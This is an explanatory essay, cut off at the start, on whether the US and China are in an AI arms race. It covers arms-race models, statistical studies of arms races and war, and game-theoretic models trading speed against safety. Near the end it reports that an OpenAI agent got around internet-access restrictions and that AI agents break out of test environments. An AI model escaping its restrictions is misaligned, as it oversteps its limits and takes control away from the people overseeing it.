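- a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each state back.
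- g and h are grievances, which make a state arm even if its rival has no weapons.

The build-up levels off if a × b is greater than k × l, and grows without limit if a × b is less than k × l. In the table, each state starts with 50 units of arms and has a grievance that adds 10 units a year.

| Year | Burden outweighs reaction (k = l = 0.2, a = b = 0.3) | Reaction outweighs burden (k = l = 0.3, a = b = 0.2) |
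|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 65 |
| 5 | 70 | 142 |
| 10 | 83 | 289 |
| 20 | 94 | 909 |

In the stable case, neither state ever goes above 100 units. In the runaway case, only something outside the equations can stop the build-up, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or a war. Strong reactions can also lead to disarmament. If goodwill replaced the grievances, so that g and h were −10, the two runaway states would disarm if both started below 100 units and race if both started above it.

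The states in Richardson's model don't make decisions. He said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think." The equations also don't predict when an arms race turns into a war. The burden terms, a and b, are fairly large for missiles because taxpayers have to pay for them. AI is unusual because a data centre earns money from civilian customers, so its owner may feel hardly any burden from building another.

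### Disputes that became wars

The statistical argument about arms races and war began with *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979), which compared 99 disputes between major powers. Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high result as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

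Wallace's index multiplies the rates at which two states increase their arms spending, so a one-sided build-up can score as a race. If both states raise spending by 10% a year, they score 100. If one raises it by 40% and the other by 3%, they score 120, although the second state is hardly racing. Critics also complained that they couldn't reproduce the index.

Erich Weede, a German sociologist, objected in 1980 to how Wallace had counted wars. Wallace counted many pairs of enemies in the two world wars as separate wars, but countries joined those wars largely because others already had. If 20 of Wallace's 23 wars after an arms race were parts of the two world wars, counting them as two wars would leave only 5 wars in 10 disputes. That is still a high rate, but it rests on very few events.

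Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the test on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, and the link between arms races and war nearly disappeared. He counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year over the previous three years.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table shows one of her results, using Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes.

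| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's difference could easily be due to chance, since one fewer war would have cut his figure from 23% to 15%. In Sample's data, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race still ended without war. Her later work found a much weaker link between arms races and war among major powers after 1945, probably because of nuclear weapons, so her older cases may not apply well to the United States and China.

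### States arm when they expect to fight

None of these figures shows that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking researchers to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostility caused both the arming and the war.

Hostility alone could produce figures like Sample's. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter enemies and 400 milder disputes. Whether or not the states have armed, 30% of the disputes between bitter enemies and 5% of the milder ones become wars. States have armed before 80 of the 100 disputes between bitter enemies, but before only 20 of the 400 milder ones.

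| | Disputes | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 100 | 24 + 1 = 25 | 25% |
| Without one | 400 | 6 + 19 = 25 | 6% |

Arming makes no difference to the risk of war in this example, but disputes after an arms race become wars four times as often.

The early studies made a second error, which can hide successful deterrence. They looked only at disputes, so they missed any that arming had prevented. For example, if 100 unarmed pairs of rivals had 40 disputes and 4 wars, and 100 armed pairs had 16 disputes and 3 wars, disputes would be almost twice as likely to become wars among the armed pairs (19% against 10%), even though those pairs fought fewer wars.

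Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by first identifying arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which counts against the idea that arming usually deters. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes some of the effect of hostility, but not all of it, because a rivalry can get worse just before the two states start to arm.

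It is also unclear why states race, since an arms race is expensive and both sides would do better to settle their dispute before starting one. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* proposes that states race because they are unsure of each other, and that racing reveals information. It finds that races are most likely when stakes and uncertainty are both high. Both are high for the United States and China in AI.

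Studies of deterrence give more practical guidance than studies of arms races. Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) examined 58 cases in which a state tried to protect another country from a threatened attack. Protection worked better when the defender could deny the attacker a quick local victory, and when it answered threats firmly and matched concessions. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that states were less likely to start disputes with countries whose allies had promised to defend them, but more likely to start disputes when their own allies had promised to help or stay out of it. For Taiwan, these findings favour mines, missiles and clear commitments over a bigger American lead in AI.

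### Is there a military AI race?

Even the basic figures on military AI spending are poor. The American analyst Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied 343 Chinese contracts for AI equipment and put the Chinese military's yearly AI spending at $1.6 billion or more. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, still little more than 1% of its budget. These figures cover different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

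Total military spending doesn't clearly pass Diehl's test either. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in each of the three years to 2025, just under his 8% threshold, and American increases were smaller. That could change, because Trump has called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026.

Scharre argues that militaries are adopting AI as a general-purpose technology, much as they once adopted electricity, rather than racing to build a weapon. He still sees a danger that fear of falling behind will push them to field AI before they have tested it properly, or to hand decisions to it because a human would be too slow.

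What each side builds, and why, is better evidence of a race. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years, which it said was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. It missed the target, reportedly delivering hundreds. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the following year American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. In its 2019 defence white paper, China described war as becoming "intelligentised". Its military parade in September 2025 included very large uncrewed submarines and drones designed to fly alongside piloted fighters, though a parade doesn't show how well their software works.

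Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, thinks research on arms races between such rivals has stalled because motives are hard to measure, and suggests dividing each pair's history into periods of rivalry before looking for races. The Pentagon describes the American military AI build-up as a response to China. China's build-up is probably a response to America too, so "arms race" seems a fair name for the competition in drones and other autonomous weapons, though not yet for the two countries' military spending as a whole.

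*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the race to AGI as one of five contests, using a list drawn up by RAND researchers. The others are adopting AI across the economy, dominating the world market, adopting AI for military and intelligence work, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. A country can lead in one and trail in another. Jackson adds that the first country to reach AGI might not benefit most. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion a year from AGI but loses $60 billion a year to accidents and misuse. A rival that starts two years later, with the same yearly gains but only $30 billion in yearly losses, would overtake it in total net gains before the end of the fifth year.

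America's leaders talk as though they are racing to AGI. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build it. It is much less clear whether China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese dash for superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could start one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China doesn't yet seem bent on getting there first. If they are right, Washington is trying to deter a rival when it is actually in a spiral, where each side's efforts to protect itself provoke the other.

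Rendall and colleagues describe how a military AI race could end in war even if nobody wanted one. Military staffs can count missiles but can't measure AI ability, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know the other had already broken into its networks. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a state losing ground might let software decide whether to launch its nuclear missiles.

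### Speed bought with safety

A race could also end in an accident. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

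Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. The two values are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to compete. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, which means an 80% chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.5, it can choose 0.4.

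Averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case, and here having fewer teams also makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team without this information has to balance the risk against an average chance of winning, while a team that can see a rival close behind knows that a little extra safety would lose it the race.

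Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule that the winner gives away part of its profits. If it gives half to causes that the losers value as much as a success of their own, effective enmity falls by half. For two teams that start at e = 1 and have full information, that would cut the risk from 67% to 42%. The rule is meant for companies, but they face the same commitment problem as states, because a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

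*Against racing to AGI* makes the related argument that a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level the developer knows how to control. When a system gets close to that level, the developer has to stop until safety research catches up, and a race makes it harder to stop. A race also gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives.

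The numbers in Armstrong and colleagues' model aren't forecasts. The model assumes that safety measures always slow development, but a company whose product misbehaves may have to withdraw it, so carelessness can also cause delays. The idea that close races are the most dangerous probably holds despite this.

### What separates racing from restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two countries would choose to race. Each country picks either a careful or an accelerated approach.

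- A is what a country gains by reaching AGI first.
- B is what it gains by coming second.
- x is the chance that a careful country wins against an accelerating one, and is below 50%.
- c is the harm both countries suffer if either accelerates.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, each country's results are as follows:

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
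| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

With c at 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both get 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 25, a country that trusts its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too. The best response to a careful rival changes when c passes (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 16 here.

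Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. It loses c whether or not it accelerates, so accelerating leaves it 16 points better off however bad the disaster is. The result is bleaker in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the shared catastrophe likewise cancels out of both players' calculations, and fear that the other will deploy first drives them to race as if there were no danger.

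Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real situation is closer to the version with high c, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race for it to risk a great-power war, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. On that view, both governments should prefer joint restraint to racing, provided each can be confident the other is holding back.

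Expecting AGI soon makes restraint harder. Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, with both countries earning ordinary returns from AI along the way. In the earlier example with c = 10, accelerating alone gains 6 points. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, restraint holds as long as ordinary returns are at least 0.67 points a round higher under mutual caution than for a country that accelerates alone. If the chance is 50%, they have to be at least 6 points higher.

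Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) adds sabotage as an option. Cooperation would give the United States and China the fastest growth, but in the basic game both choose to sabotage each other. New "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse. So does repeated play, although it helps in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a country that cheats there loses future cooperation. In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible only with added risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls. Models like these can show which beliefs lead to racing, but not whether those beliefs are true.

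### Chips, copies and visible sites

The physical side of AI changes several of these quantities. If both countries already use every chip they can get, ordering their laboratories to hurry may gain them little. In the example with c at 10, raising x from 30% to 40% lowers the reward for accelerating from 16 to 8, and restraint becomes possible. But a laboratory that is short of chips can still go faster by using fewer of them for safety tests, so a cap on chips slows the race but doesn't necessarily make laboratories more careful.

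Copying also makes losing less bad. If the second country could soon copy most of the winner's work, B might rise from 20 to 60, which again cuts the reward for accelerating to 8. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, copying lowers enmity, because a rival's success matters less, but also shrinks the leader's margin. If it halves both, Δ/e stays the same and so does the danger. Conversely, export controls may widen America's lead, which gives American companies more room to be careful, but they also increase hostility.

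Large data centres let rivals estimate each other's computing power from satellite images. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race to AGI could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what the other side has. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because it makes companies and governments take less care. Armstrong and colleagues' result supports Brundage, at least when enmity is high. Knowing whether a rival is being careful would help most, since Abraham and colleagues find that restraint depends on each side being able to check. Satellite images can show how many chips a rival has room for, but not how well it tests its models.

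A photograph of a data centre also cannot show what the chips are for. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is seeking military dominance through AI. American companies would almost certainly build gigawatt data centres anyway, say with a 95% chance if the suspicion is right and 90% if it is wrong, so seeing one raises Beijing's estimate only to 21%. If the United States had a 90% chance of building a new missile base if the suspicion is right and 10% if it is wrong, seeing the base would raise the estimate to 69%. Civilian construction should therefore do little to reassure or alarm anyone, but a government that already expects the worst can interpret it as a military build-up, and photographs cannot disprove that interpretation.

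Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. To tell military from civilian AI, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military systems easy to recognise, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. This could avoid the need for such intrusive inspections, but states that joined would give up the advantage of hiding military work inside civilian projects, so those with the most to hide would be the least likely to join.

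### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Trump opposed a slowdown, and Rendall and colleagues quote his view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

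On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary. Auditors might make careless work harder to hide, but the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one of its AI agents got around restrictions on internet access. It paused because its own safeguards had failed, not because of an agreement with rivals. Developers can evidently stop when they expect an accident to harm them, which the most pessimistic race models do not allow for. But a pause by one company is limited evidence, because the company can resume whenever it decides that a competitor is getting too close.

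Washington and Beijing have also begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if AI agents keep breaking out of their test environments. Neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to verify compliance with one. The talks could still change what each side believes about the dangers. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both sides must share the belief that c is high before they can agree to slow down.
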